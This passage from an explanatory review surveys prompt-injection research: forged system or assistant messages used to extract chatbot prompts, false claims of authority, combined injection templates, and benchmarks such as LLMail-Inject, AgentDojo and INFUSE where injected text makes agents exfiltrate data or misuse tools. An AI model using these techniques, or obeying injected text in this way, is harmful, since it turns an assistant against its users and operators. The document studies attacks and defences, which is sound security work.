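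Kaya and colleagues took the missing kind of measurement, but with their own injections instead of HouYi's. They built a simulated shop chatbot and tested it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of their attacks was a request for the chatbot to write code. When the request was typed in as an ordinary user message and the system prompt set no firm limits, it succeeded in 11 of 110 runs, ten of them on Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the system prompt prohibited unrelated tasks, the attack never succeeded.

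The same wording did not make another attack less successful. The researchers gave the chatbot a tool for sending notifications to a company's Slack channels, and tried to make it post a link chosen by the attacker to everyone in the company. This worked in 37% of runs with the weak system prompt, and in 38% and 37% with two stricter ones. The stricter prompts limited what the chatbot should talk about, but the attack changed how it used a tool it was supposed to use. When the researchers also added rules to the tool's own instructions, success rates in their experiments fell by 40% to 75%.

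Tags had mixed effects. Kaya and colleagues placed an injection in a product page that the chatbot would retrieve, and tested it with and without tags around the retrieved text. With the weak system prompt, tags reduced the injection's success rate on OpenAI's models from 38% to 8% when the text was in a separate system message. On Gemini models, with the text in an assistant message, tags raised the rate from 30% to 60%. The exact figures are uncertain because they are averages over a few models with ten runs each, but developers can't assume that tags will help on every model.

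These injections were all fairly simple. The researchers wrote five variants for each goal, kept the most effective one, and did not try to develop stronger attacks. The result of zero for the coding request therefore shows that an explicit rule stops a casual attacker, but it doesn't show whether a search like HouYi's would find an injection that works.

### Later tests on live applications

Liu and colleagues warned that their results might not stay reproducible as vendors added protection and changed their models. Since 2023, model developers have trained models to give system messages priority over user messages, as OpenAI does with its ranking of roles. Many applications have also gained tools, so an injection can now make them take actions as well as produce text. Later tests on live products give some idea of the effect of these changes.

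Kaya and colleagues studied 17 plugins that let website owners add a chatbot without building one. More than 10,000 websites used them in August 2024. The researchers sampled 300 sites that used the most popular plugin and asked each chatbot for its system prompt. A plain request worked on only 1% of the sites.

They then exploited a flaw in eight of the 17 plugins, used on about 8,000 websites. These plugins sent the conversation history from the visitor's browser with every new message, and the server did not check whether the visitor had changed it. An attacker could therefore insert a message and label it as coming from the assistant or, in seven of the eight, from the system. The researchers extracted a prompt from 56% of the chatbots with a forged system message, 55% with a forged assistant message, and 73% with the two methods together. They had no original prompts to compare, so they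 counted a leak when at least three sentences looked like a developer's instructions.

A forged message serves the same purpose as HouYi's separator, but more directly, because it has a real role marker that the model has learned to trust. In the simulated chatbot with the weak system prompt, OpenAI's models carried out the coding request in 49 of 50 runs when it came in a system message, and in none of 50 when it came in a user message.

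So training on roles can protect an application well against simple injections if the application keeps the roles intact. Developers can deal with forged messages through ordinary software engineering, by storing the conversation on the server or signing each message so that the server can detect changes. The maker of the most popular plugin moved message handling to its servers within about two months of the researchers' report. Another maker replied that some customers' workflows depended on editing messages, and only added a warning to its logs.

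Other tests suggest that system prompts remain easy to extract even without such a flaw. Yang and colleagues used hostile requests from public security communities on six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe and Coze. Depending on the platform, 81% to 93.5% of applications leaked their prompts. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) reports leak rates of 88.5% to 95.3%, depending on the category, for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) covers 10,000 custom GPTs and reports a rate above 98.8%.

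These rates are much higher than the 1% for a plain request, mainly because the attackers used requests designed to cause leaks and could try several. The targets also differ from many of HouYi's. A custom GPT usually has a system prompt and shows the model's answer directly, whereas DecisionAI rephrases the input and forces the output into a format. High leak rates on custom GPTs therefore don't imply that every kind of application leaks as easily.

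Instructions to keep the prompt secret seem to offer little protection. In the study of 10,000 custom GPTs, 77.5% of those with defences still leaked to basic attacks. About 52% of the leaking applications in Yang and colleagues' test had such instructions, but we can't tell from that figure alone how well they work, because the researchers do not report how many of the applications that kept their prompts secret also had them.

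Neither Kaya and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran HouYi, so we can't tell from their results how it would perform on current products. But their results show that anyone repeating the 2023 evaluation should record more than whether an injection worked. The role in which the injected text reached the model can matter as much as its wording, and an application that refuses to write code may still let an attacker control its tools.

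## Whether elaborate injections work better than simple ones

The tests of HouYi did not establish whether an injection needs several parts. Benchmarks can test this more directly because the tester controls the application and can run the same injected task with and without each addition. In four benchmarks from 2024 to 2026 that allow this comparison, extra parts raised the success rate on some models, barely changed it on others, and more than halved it on one. Text tailored to the application, such as a message supposedly from someone in charge, made a much larger difference.

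### An attack as a function

Yupei Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind HouYi, presented a formal framework for injections at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. They describe every task as an instruction followed by data. A hiring program, for example, might ask a model whether an applicant has three years' experience with a certain programming tool. That question is the target instruction, sᵗ, and the text of the résumé is the target data, xᵗ. The program appends the data to the instruction, written sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ, and sends the combined text to the model f, which returns the answer f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ).

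The injected task also has an instruction, sᵉ, and data, xᵉ. The applicant might want the model to print a particular word, and the word is "yes". He can't change the program's question, but he controls his own résumé. An attack is therefore a function A that takes the résumé and the injected task and returns a compromised résumé, written x̃:

x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

The program then sends sᵗ ⊕ x̃ to the model. In the notation of Damianakis and Psounis, T(C, x) describes where the attacker's text enters the prompt, and the function A describes how the attacker builds it.

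The attacks that Yupei Liu's group tested differ only in what the attacker puts between the real data and the injected task:

| Attack | Compromised data | What the addition does |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | xᵗ ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | no addition |
| Escape characters | xᵗ ⊕ c ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | c, such as a line break, makes the injected task look like a separate passage |
| Context ignoring | xᵗ ⊕ i ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | i tells the model to drop the target task |
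| Fake completion | xᵗ ⊕ r ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | r poses as the finished answer to the target task |
| Combined | xᵗ ⊕ c ⊕ r ⊕ c ⊕ i ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | all three, with c used twice to set r and i apart |

In HouYi's terms, xᵗ is the framework, c, r and i are separators, and the injected task is the disruptor. Unlike the combined attack, HouYi adapts its separators to the application. Yupei Liu and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the target task can write r to match it, for instance as a short summary if the program summarises texts, but in their experiments they used the same generic announcement for every task. A generic announcement suits an applicant who submits one résumé and never gets to use the hiring program, whereas HouYi needs to query an application many times.

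### The combined attack on the models of 2023

The researchers tested the five attacks on ten models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They used seven standard language tasks: detecting duplicate sentences, hate speech and spam, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, correcting grammar, and summarising. Each task served as both a target task and an injected task, which gives 49 combinations. For each combination, they sampled 100 pairs of examples.

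Their main score compares the model's output with the correct answer to the injected task. If the injected task is to label a review as positive or negative, the attack scores 1 for the right label and 0 for anything else. An attack therefore counts as a failure if the model follows the injected instruction but gets the answer wrong. To correct for this, they also measured a matching rate, which compares the output with the answer the same model gives when it receives the injected task alone.

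The correction matters most for summaries. When the injected task was summarisation, the combined attack scored only about 0.40 on GPT-4, but GPT-4 scored 0.41 when the researchers asked it for such summaries directly. The low score reflects how hard it is to match a reference summary, not resistance to the attack.

Averaged over all pairings on GPT-4, the naive attack scored 0.62, context ignoring 0.65, escape characters 0.66, fake completion 0.70 and the combined attack 0.75. GPT-4 averaged only 0.76 on the injected tasks when it received them directly, so the combined attack had almost no room to improve. The naive attack, with no additions, reached about four fifths of that 0.76. Putting the instruction in a system message and the data in a user message did not protect GPT-4.

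Across the ten models, the combined attack had an average success score of 0.62 and a matching rate of 0.78. Larger models tended to be easier to inject, and the researchers suspect this is because larger models follow instructions better. The correlation between model size and attack success was 0.63, which is borderline statistically significant with only ten models.

Yupei Liu and colleagues also tested ten defences. The five that try to keep the model on the target task reduced the combined attack's average on GPT-4 from 0.75 to between 0.21 and 0.48. Paraphrasing the data beforehand gave the lowest figure, but it made some applications useless. GPT-4's score for grammar correction fell from 0.48 to 0.01 even without an attack, presumably because a paraphrase no longer contains the sentence the user wanted corrected.

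The other five defences try to detect an injection. The most accurate one tells the model to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows. If the string is missing from the answer, the model has probably followed an instruction in that text instead. This check missed at most 12% of combined attacks on any target task and rarely raised a false alarm. It was much worse at catching some of the simpler attacks. With grammar correction as the target task and sentiment analysis as the injected one, it missed 53% of naive attacks, 76% of those that told the model to ignore its task and 86% of fake completions, but none that used a line break. The check therefore seems to catch combined attacks because of their line breaks, and an attacker who expected it would do better to leave them out.

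### The CISPA evaluation

Seven textbook tasks are a narrow sample of what people build with language models, and an attacker is unlikely to want any of them done. In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the seven target tasks and added 30 system prompts that developers had written for custom GPTs. They also collected 185 injected tasks, of which 86 comply with model vendors' usage policies and 99 do not.

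They also collected 21 attack instructions, which are texts meant to make the model carry out the injected task. Five are the attacks in the table above, which they call simple. The other 16, which they call complex, are mostly jailbreak texts with role play, invented scenarios or emotional appeals.

This gives 37 × 185 × 21 = 143,745 combinations. GPT-4o-mini judged an attack successful if the answer addressed the injected task and was not a refusal. Its judgments agreed with human labels on 92% of a test set. It gave one verdict per answer, so a failure doesn't show how far the attack got.

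The average success rates on Llama 3, in its version with 8 billion parameters, and on GPT-5-mini were:

| Comparison | Llama 3 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from real GPTs | 32.04% | 28.3% |
| Laboratory tasks | 11.86% | 6.62% |
| Requests that comply with usage policies | 48.44% | 43.14% |
| Requests that violate them | 13.29% | 10.26% |
| Simple attack instructions | 39.71% | 32.05% |
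| Complex attack instructions | 24.63% | 21.74% |

The main experiment also covered Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini. On all three models, simple instructions did better than complex ones for every combination of application type and request type, including requests that violate usage policies, where a jailbreak should help most. The average success rate across these models was 62% for simple instructions with a compliant request on prompts from real GPTs, and 5% for complex instructions with a policy-violating request on laboratory tasks.

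In an appendix, Cui and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini to check whether the pattern holds for a newer model. It did, but attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5-mini (24%) than on GPT-4o-mini (17%). GPT-5-mini resisted most of the policy-violating requests but readily carried out harmless ones.

### Parts, jailbreaks and fitted separators

These results are weak evidence that attackers waste their effort on elaborate injections, because the study doesn't classify instructions as simple or complex by their number of parts. It counts the combined attack as simple and a one-line polite request as complex, apparently because of the collection the request came from.

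The results for each attack are more useful. Before testing defences, Cui and colleagues ran all 21 attack instructions without any defence on 37 injected tasks, one from each category. The Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini columns in the table below come from these runs. The GPT-4 column repeats the scores from 2024, which use different tasks and a different measure, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

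| Attack | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.62 | 41% | 35% |
| Escape characters | 0.66 | 41% | 34% |
| Context ignoring | 0.65 | 44% | 18% |
| Fake completion | 0.70 | 40% | 28% |
| Combined | 0.75 | 41% | 15% |

On Llama 3, the additions made almost no difference. On GPT-4o-mini, telling the model to ignore its task roughly halved the success rate, and the combined attack was the least successful of the five. GPT-5-mini gave similar results on the full set of injected tasks. The line-break-only attack and the naive attack had the highest success rates of all 21 attacks, at 40% and 39%, and the combined attack ranked fifteenth.

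A likely reason is that OpenAI trained the model to follow a ranking of roles, so an explicit order to ignore the system instructions may help it recognise an attack. Cui and colleagues suggest that simple instructions succeed because they resemble what users normally type. That explains the naive attack well, but it hardly fits the combined attack, which they also call simple.

The researchers found a similar effect with InjecGuard, a classifier that screens text before it reaches the model. It let through 70% of the naive attacks and none of the combined ones. Phrases meant to help an injection succeed can also make it easier to detect.

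To help explain their results, Cui and colleagues also measured how much of Llama 3's attention stayed on the original instruction, assuming that an attack works by drawing attention away from it. For compliant requests on laboratory tasks, the score fell from 0.63 with no attack to 0.47 with simple instructions and 0.36 with complex ones. The complex instructions should therefore have worked better, but they worked worse. They may have drawn more attention simply because they were longer.

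The jailbreak texts are also a poor test of careful, multi-part injections. Some came from an online game, and a few of these are mainly requests for the model's own instructions, with the injected task inserted where it makes little sense. One requests a list of the circumstances in which the model would do the task, rather than the task itself, and it succeeded only 3% of the time on Llama 3. Weak texts like this explain only part of the gap. Without three of them and the one-line request, the complex average on the 37 injected tasks rises from 26% to 29%, still well below the simple group's 41%.

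More importantly, Cui and colleagues used fixed texts, including the same generic fake completion as in the 2024 benchmark, whereas HouYi fits its semantic separators to each application. Their results are good evidence against pasting in a jailbreak from elsewhere, but they don't show whether a separator written for the application would help. A tester could find out by giving each application the same injected tasks with no separator, with a generic separator and with one written for that application, allowing the same number of attempts for each.

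### System prompts as stand-ins for applications

Of the 37 real-world applications mentioned in the paper's abstract, seven are the laboratory tasks and 30 are real system prompts that the researchers ran on models they chose. They avoided live products for ethical reasons, so their test applications had none of the input handling, output formats and time limits that stopped early injections on products such as DecisionAI. The test applications also had no tools, so an injection could change only what the model wrote.

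The higher success rate on real prompts depends partly on what counts as an injection. In the paper's printed examples, the injected text comes directly after the user's question, so the model may take it for a second question from the same person. The most vulnerable prompt, with a success rate of 63% on Llama 3, describes a virtual girlfriend and doesn't restrict what the user may talk about. In one successful attack, the injected text asked for an analysis of electric-car sales, which a user could probably have got just by asking. HouYi's results for general-purpose chatbots have the same weakness.

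By contrast, attacks on the spam detector, which should answer with one of two labels, succeeded only 6% of the time. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the open-ended design of many real GPTs. The gap between 32% and 12% may therefore depend more on how narrow a task is than on whether it comes from a laboratory. A real product with a narrow task might resist injection as well as the spam detector did. One of the real prompts, which converts commands into a fixed format, was also hard to inject.

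The low success rate for policy-violating requests is also ambiguous. A model may refuse to write malware no matter who asks, so a failed attack of this kind may reflect only its safety training and not resistance to injection. The corresponding rate from the 2024 benchmark would help distinguish the two.

### A false claim of authority

*LongPIBench*, published in August 2026 with Yupei Liu as first author, tests applications in which a model reviews a scientific paper, screens a résumé, reviews a change to a program or summarises an email thread. The attacker wants a high rating for the paper, a place on the shortlist, approval of the change, or their own link in the summary. The inputs range from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens.

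The benchmark includes the five attacks from 2024 and one more, in which the injected text claims to come from someone with authority over the task. For a paper, the claimed sender is the conference's organising committee; for a résumé, someone on the hiring side; and for a code change, a senior engineer.

On the email task with Llama 3.1 8B, the naive attack succeeded 21% of the time, the combined attack 25% and the false claim of authority 70%. Each figure comes from 100 examples, so the sampling error can reach almost ten percentage points either way. The difference between 21% and 25% could easily be chance, but the false claim clearly did better. A later table in the paper gives 97% instead of 70% for what appears to be the same test, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

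Averaging the paper's results over eight models and four tasks gives much the same picture:

| Models | Naive | Combined | False authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 56% | 60% | 88% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only | 24% | 30% | 81% |

Combining techniques did help in one case. In résumé screening with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the naive attack succeeded 58% of the time and the combined attack 92%. But telling the model to ignore its instructions, without the other parts, worked 88% of the time. The same kind of command halved the success rate on GPT-4o-mini in the CISPA evaluation, so an addition that helps an attack on one model can weaken it on another.

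The false claim also worked on newer models. Averaged over the four tasks, it succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B. With no attack, these models gave the attacker's preferred result 8% and 10% of the time.

An injection that falsely claims authority needs no separator, doesn't present the task as finished, and may not even tell the model to disregard anything. HouYi's design leaves out this kind of social engineering. The example in *LongPIBench* also names the right organisation, states that the organisers have already decided to accept the paper, gives reasons for the decision and asks for a rating that agrees with it. *LongPIBench* doesn't report results for these elements separately, so part of the success may come from how well the text fits the task.

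Fit also seems to matter for injections found by automated search. GCG uses a model's internal gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes a chosen answer more likely. In the CISPA evaluation, it ranked only tenth of 21 on Llama 3. Cui and colleagues had run the search without the system prompt because their attacker could not see it. In *LongPIBench*, the search optimised the injected text for each document, and GCG succeeded between 81% and 100% of the time on Llama 3.1. The two evaluations differ in other ways, but a string that suits one prompt may well fail when the surrounding text changes.

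The position of the injected text also made a large difference. In code review, a false claim of authority succeeded 53% of the time when it was on the first line and 87% when it was on the last. That 34-point gain is far larger than the average gain from combining the older attacks. A tester who compares two injections should therefore put them in the same place.

The simple defences that developers write into a prompt hardly affected this attack. Averaged over the four tasks on Llama 3.1, it succeeded 98% of the time without a defence and between 96% and 98% with a warning, delimiters or a repeated instruction. In the 2024 benchmark, the same three kinds of defence roughly halved the combined attack's score on GPT-4. The two tests also used different models and document lengths, so the attack may not be the only reason the results differ.

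### Injected tasks written for their context

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing attacks and defences, fits the injected task itself to the application. Many benchmarks instead use a request unrelated to the surrounding document, such as a geography question. For each example, Geng and colleagues gave a language model the target instruction, the document and an attacker's aim, and had it write a request that suited the document. The aims were to plant a phishing link, advertise a product, falsely tell users that they had lost access, or fake a system failure.

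They then compared the combined attack with what they call the direct attack, which inserts only the bare request into the document. Across 13 datasets on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the direct attack succeeded 56% of the time and the combined attack 72%. *LongPIBench* found a much smaller gain from combining on most models.

The bare request also worked on commercial models from 2025. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, it succeeded 83% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, 70% on GPT-5 and 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 76% of the time, about twice the rate of the naive attack in the CISPA evaluation. The difference may be partly because the requests suited their documents, but the two studies also used different applications, goals and judges.

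With a defence in place, the extra parts often stopped helping. Geng and colleagues tested eight defences, and five of them stopped the combined attack more often than the bare request:

| Defence | How it works | Direct | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 56% | 72% |
| PISanitizer | cleans the document | 11% | 4% |
| DataFilter | cleans the document | 37% | 22% |
| DataSentinel | detects injections | 26% | 12% |
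| PromptGuard | detects injections | 30% | 25% |
| PIGuard | detects injections | 27% | 22% |

Two other defences stopped the bare request more often. The eighth defence, AttentionTracker, blocked nearly every attack but also rejected so many clean documents that the applications became almost useless.

The detectors had done far better on two older, less realistic benchmarks, one of them by Yupei Liu and colleagues. On both, Geng and colleagues measured a success rate of zero for attacks against PromptGuard and PIGuard. A request that suits its document may be harder to distinguish from the real content. But *PIArena* also includes much longer documents, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the requests. A developer who has tested a detector only with requests unrelated to the document still has little reason to trust it against a planted advertisement or a false billing notice.

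Geng and colleagues' strongest attack adapts its wording to the defence. A language model rewrites the request in ten different styles, for instance as a note from the document's author, and tries several versions of each. If they all fail, it revises them, making the text less conspicuous if the defence caught it and more insistent if the model ignored it. This attack succeeded 99% of the time with no defence and 86% of the time against PISanitizer.

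Some of this success may come from making more attempts, as with HouYi's improvement over its pilot study. The search can make dozens of attempts and stops at its first success, while the direct and combined attacks use one fixed text for each example.

In another experiment, the injected task is nearly the same as the target task. The application answers questions from retrieved documents, and the attacker plants a document that contains a false answer but may contain no instructions. The attack succeeded 81% of the time both without a defence and with PIGuard, and 67% of the time with PISanitizer. It can be simpler than any of the injections above, but like the restaurant owner's false praise, it is hardly a prompt injection, and even perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop it.

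## Scoring an attack stage by stage: LLMail-Inject and agent benchmarks

In most of the benchmarks above, the testers put the injected text straight into the prompt and checked the model's answer. An attacker who emails someone's mail assistant faces more obstacles. The assistant has to retrieve the email, any detector has to let it through, the model has to call a tool such as the one that sends mail, and the call has to contain the recipient and text that the attacker wanted. If a tester records only whether the whole attack succeeded, a failure doesn't show which step stopped it. An email that the assistant never retrieved is no evidence that the model would have resisted it. (These steps all belong to one attempt, whereas a kill chain divides a whole incident into stages.)

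### How stage rates combine

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 injected emails to a mail assistant and counts how many get past each stage. The numbers here are invented:

| Stage | Emails left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The tester sends the email | 1,000 | |
| The assistant retrieves it | 800 | 80% |
| The detector lets it through | 400 | 50% |
| The model calls the mail tool | 40 | 10% |
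| The call has the right recipient and text | 20 | 50% |

The end-to-end success rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, which is also the product of the four shares: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02. The multiplication works because each share is a conditional rate, which counts only the emails that passed every earlier stage. If R, U, T and A stand for the four stages after sending, and the bar means "given that", then:

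P(R, U, T, A) = P(R) × P(U | R) × P(T | R, U) × P(A | R, U, T)

Testers often measure the parts of a system separately, which gives different rates. With the detector switched off, the model in this example might call the mail tool for 240 of the 800 retrieved emails, or 30%. Using 30% in place of the 10% would give an end-to-end rate of 6%, three times the true one. The 30% would be correct only if the emails the detector lets through triggered the tool as often as the ones it stops. Here the detector stopped 200 of the 240 emails that would have triggered the tool, perhaps because blunt commands are both effective and easy to spot.

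If a better detector lets through half as many emails, the end-to-end attack success rate falls by half only if the emails that still get through succeed as often as before.

### A contest on a simulated mail assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest, run by Microsoft researchers and academic partners, that recorded results at each of these stages. In two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. Each submission was an email to a simulated assistant, usually meant to make the assistant send a one-word message to a given address.

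The contest had four levels:

- **Level 1:** the user asks for a summary of the two latest emails, and the attacker's email is the second.
- **Level 2:** the user asks for a summary of the ten latest emails, with the attacker's in the middle.
- **Level 3:** the user asks about a project, and the assistant searches for the ten most relevant emails. The attacker's email has to be among them.
- **Level 4:** the user asks about a budget, and the assistant searches in the same way. The attacker has to exfiltrate a profit forecast from another email, which means getting the assistant to send this private figure to the outside address.

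The organisers combined each level with each of five defences. Spotlighting puts the emails between random delimiters, replaces the spaces with a marker string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. Prompt Shield is a Microsoft classifier for detecting injections. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to flag injections. TaskTracker compares a model's internal activations before and after it reads the emails for signs that its task has changed. The fifth defence combined the other four. The four levels, five defences and two models (Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini) made 40 versions of the assistant.

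Participants knew how the defences worked, so they could adapt their attacks, but they did not know the system prompt, the exact delimiters or the name of the mail tool. They never saw the assistant's answers, only five yes-or-no results after each submission: whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether the email escaped detection, whether the model called the tool, whether the recipient was right and whether the text was right. A submission succeeded only if all five results were yes, and failed submissions carried no penalty. A real attacker would usually learn much less, since nobody tells attackers that a detector caught their email.

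### Where the submissions failed

In the first phase, the assistant retrieved about 362,000 of the 371,000 submissions. This high share says little about retrieval as an obstacle, because the first two levels always included the attacker's email. The contest ran the model even on emails that a detector had flagged, so its results show what those emails would have done:

| Retrieved emails | Not detected | Detected |
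|---|---|---|
| All | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| The model called the mail tool | 7,200 (4%) | 34,000 (19%) |
| The recipient was also right | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| The text was also right | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 undetected emails in the last row were successful attacks, which is 0.8% of all submissions. Multiplying separately measured rates would give 3.3%, about four times the real rate. The assistant retrieved 98% of the emails, about half of those escaped detection, and 6.7% of all retrieved emails produced a fully correct tool call.

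Abdelnabi and colleagues see a plausible trade-off between evading detection and making the model act, but the gap between 4% and 19% probably exaggerates it. Some participants sent harmless emails to see how the detectors reacted, which would rarely trigger the tool. The spotlighting versions also had no detector, so every email sent to them counted as undetected, and spotlighting itself made tool calls less likely.

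The 0.8% is a share of individual submissions, but an attacker can keep trying, so the researchers also measured how many teams eventually succeeded. Of the teams that tried each version of level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, 60% beat the text classifier, 53% beat spotlighting, 44% beat TaskTracker, 32% beat the LLM judge and 17% beat all the defences together.

Successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against the classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge. A few teams that needed very many tries raise these averages, which exclude teams that never succeeded. The difference still matters in practice because an attacker who sends 500 strange emails to one mailbox risks drawing attention.

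For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences by changing the classifier, the judge's prompt, TaskTracker's models and the system prompt, and by adding a blocklist of earlier attacks. Nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini, but because the organisers made several changes at once, it's unclear which one helped. The contest's detectors together also raised false alarms on 10% of 1,000 ordinary emails from the archive of the energy company Enron.

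Testers need to check that the assistant still works with a defense in place. Beyond level 1, for example, almost no attack succeeded against Phi-3 with spotlighting. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model could not handle the reformatted text. If so, it would not have given the user a proper summary either, and the low success rate would mostly reflect a broken assistant.

### Measuring useful work and attacks together

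*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures both how often agents complete users' tasks and how often attacks on those same agents succeed. Its four simulated environments are an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in an incoming email.

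Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives the security cases:

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A later description in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900.

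AgentDojo uses three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which it carries out the injection task. An agent that stopped working whenever it read an email would have a targeted attack success rate of zero, but its utility scores would be too low for practical use.

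Ordinary code checks the outcome by inspecting the environment, for example to see whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might take over the judge too.

In the 2024 tests, no model completed more than 66% of the user tasks, even without an attack. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened for injections. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often followed the injection but failed to complete the attacker's task. This failure looks like resistance in the final score, but the model may become dangerous once it gets better at using tools.

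According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, AgentDojo offers a partial remedy because testers can also give the agent each injection task as an ordinary user request. If an agent completes only 40% of these tasks when the user asks, a 30% attack success rate is close to the most an attacker could expect.

### Where the injected text enters

An agent that works in a computer's terminal opens files, checks settings, unpacks archives and reads error messages, and an attacker may control any of these. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026; not the Nguyen team that compared jailbreak judges) tested such agents on 40 tasks, including debugging, file management and deploying software. The agent could run one shell command per turn inside an isolated container.

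Their 56 attacks are designed to steal data, alter it without permission, gain privileges, disable safeguards or introduce malicious software packages. The researchers planted the attack text in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. They also recorded the type of source for everything the agent read, so that they could trace each attack to where the agent encountered it. They ran each attack only on tasks that had a suitable place for it, for a total of 26,220 attack runs without defenses across 19 models.

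They scored each run in two ways. A language model read the record of the run and judged whether the injection had changed what the agent did. Separate code looked for concrete evidence, such as a modified credentials file. The average success rate was 19.6% according to the language model and 15.4% according to the code. The language model's scores put the success rate for individual agent models between 3.2% and 41.9%.

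The two methods disagreed on about 11% of runs, usually because the agent had started on the injected task without producing the evidence that the code checked for. In a sample that three people also labelled, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the agent had complied. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, so the judge probably did better overall, but the 19.6% may well be too low.

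Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short. The same model's rate was 11.4% by the code's check.

By the judge's count, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, and the injection succeeded in 26.3%. These add up to 120.6%, so both must have happened in at least 20.6% of runs. In those runs, users got the work they asked for and had little reason to suspect an attack.

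INFUSE's overall rates combine all the entry points. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the entry point by putting the same injected text in two parts of an AgentDojo agent's prompt. One was a tool's output, where most benchmarks put it. The other was the tool's description, which tells the model what the tool does and may come from an outside supplier.

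Averaged over 13 models, the attack succeeded 37.5% of the time in the output and 31.5% in the description. These similar averages hide huge differences between models:

| Model | Tool output | Tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Gemini-3-Flash was safer than GPT-4.1 against injected text in tool outputs, but less safe against it in tool descriptions. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the safer one depended on where the text appeared. Some of these pairs may have been nearly tied, and for the median model, testing only outputs understated the higher of its two rates by 1.4 percentage points. But a developer can't know in advance whether a model is one of the exceptions. Sakib and colleagues also found that spotlighting and repeating the user's instruction helped much more against text in outputs than in descriptions.

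The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, the simple agent they used for their main tests, and replayed them with the same model and task in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of the 456 replays (22%) succeeded. Because they replayed only past successes, some might also have failed on a second try in Mini-SWE-Agent, so the commercial software may not account for all the failures.

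### Six ways to construct an injection

A benchmark also tests only certain ways of writing the injected text. To compare them, Damianakis and Psounis collected attack instructions from 20 public datasets and had 444,498 left after removing almost as many exact duplicates. Their PIAtlas taxonomy has six classes.

Besides the 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks, they labelled a random sample of 4,000 from the first phase of LLMail-Inject. One template can belong to several classes:

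| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the instruction, for example by cancelling earlier ones | 99.2% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | the apparent source, for example with a forged role marker | 35.3% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | how easily a filter can read the text, for example by encoding it | 5.4% | 69% |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply, for example a claim of authority | 29.5% | 67% |
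| Scenario framing | the situation, for example an invented role for the model | 13.6% | 4% |
| Output coercion | the form of the answer, for example by forbidding a refusal | 8.4% | 12% |

The median benchmark template combines three injection techniques from two classes, and 77% of the templates use only one or two classes. The combined attack is typical, since its several parts come from only two classes, instruction manipulation and structural spoofing. Adding parts to an injection therefore doesn't necessarily make a test broader.

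Contest participants used structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering far more often than the benchmarks do. Part of this difference comes from one benchmark, ASB, which supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates by combining 400 tool names with five wordings. Its templates contain essentially no obfuscation or social engineering. Without ASB, about 52% of the benchmark templates use social engineering, closer to the contest's 67%. About 32% use structural spoofing and 9% use obfuscation, both still far below the contest's rates.

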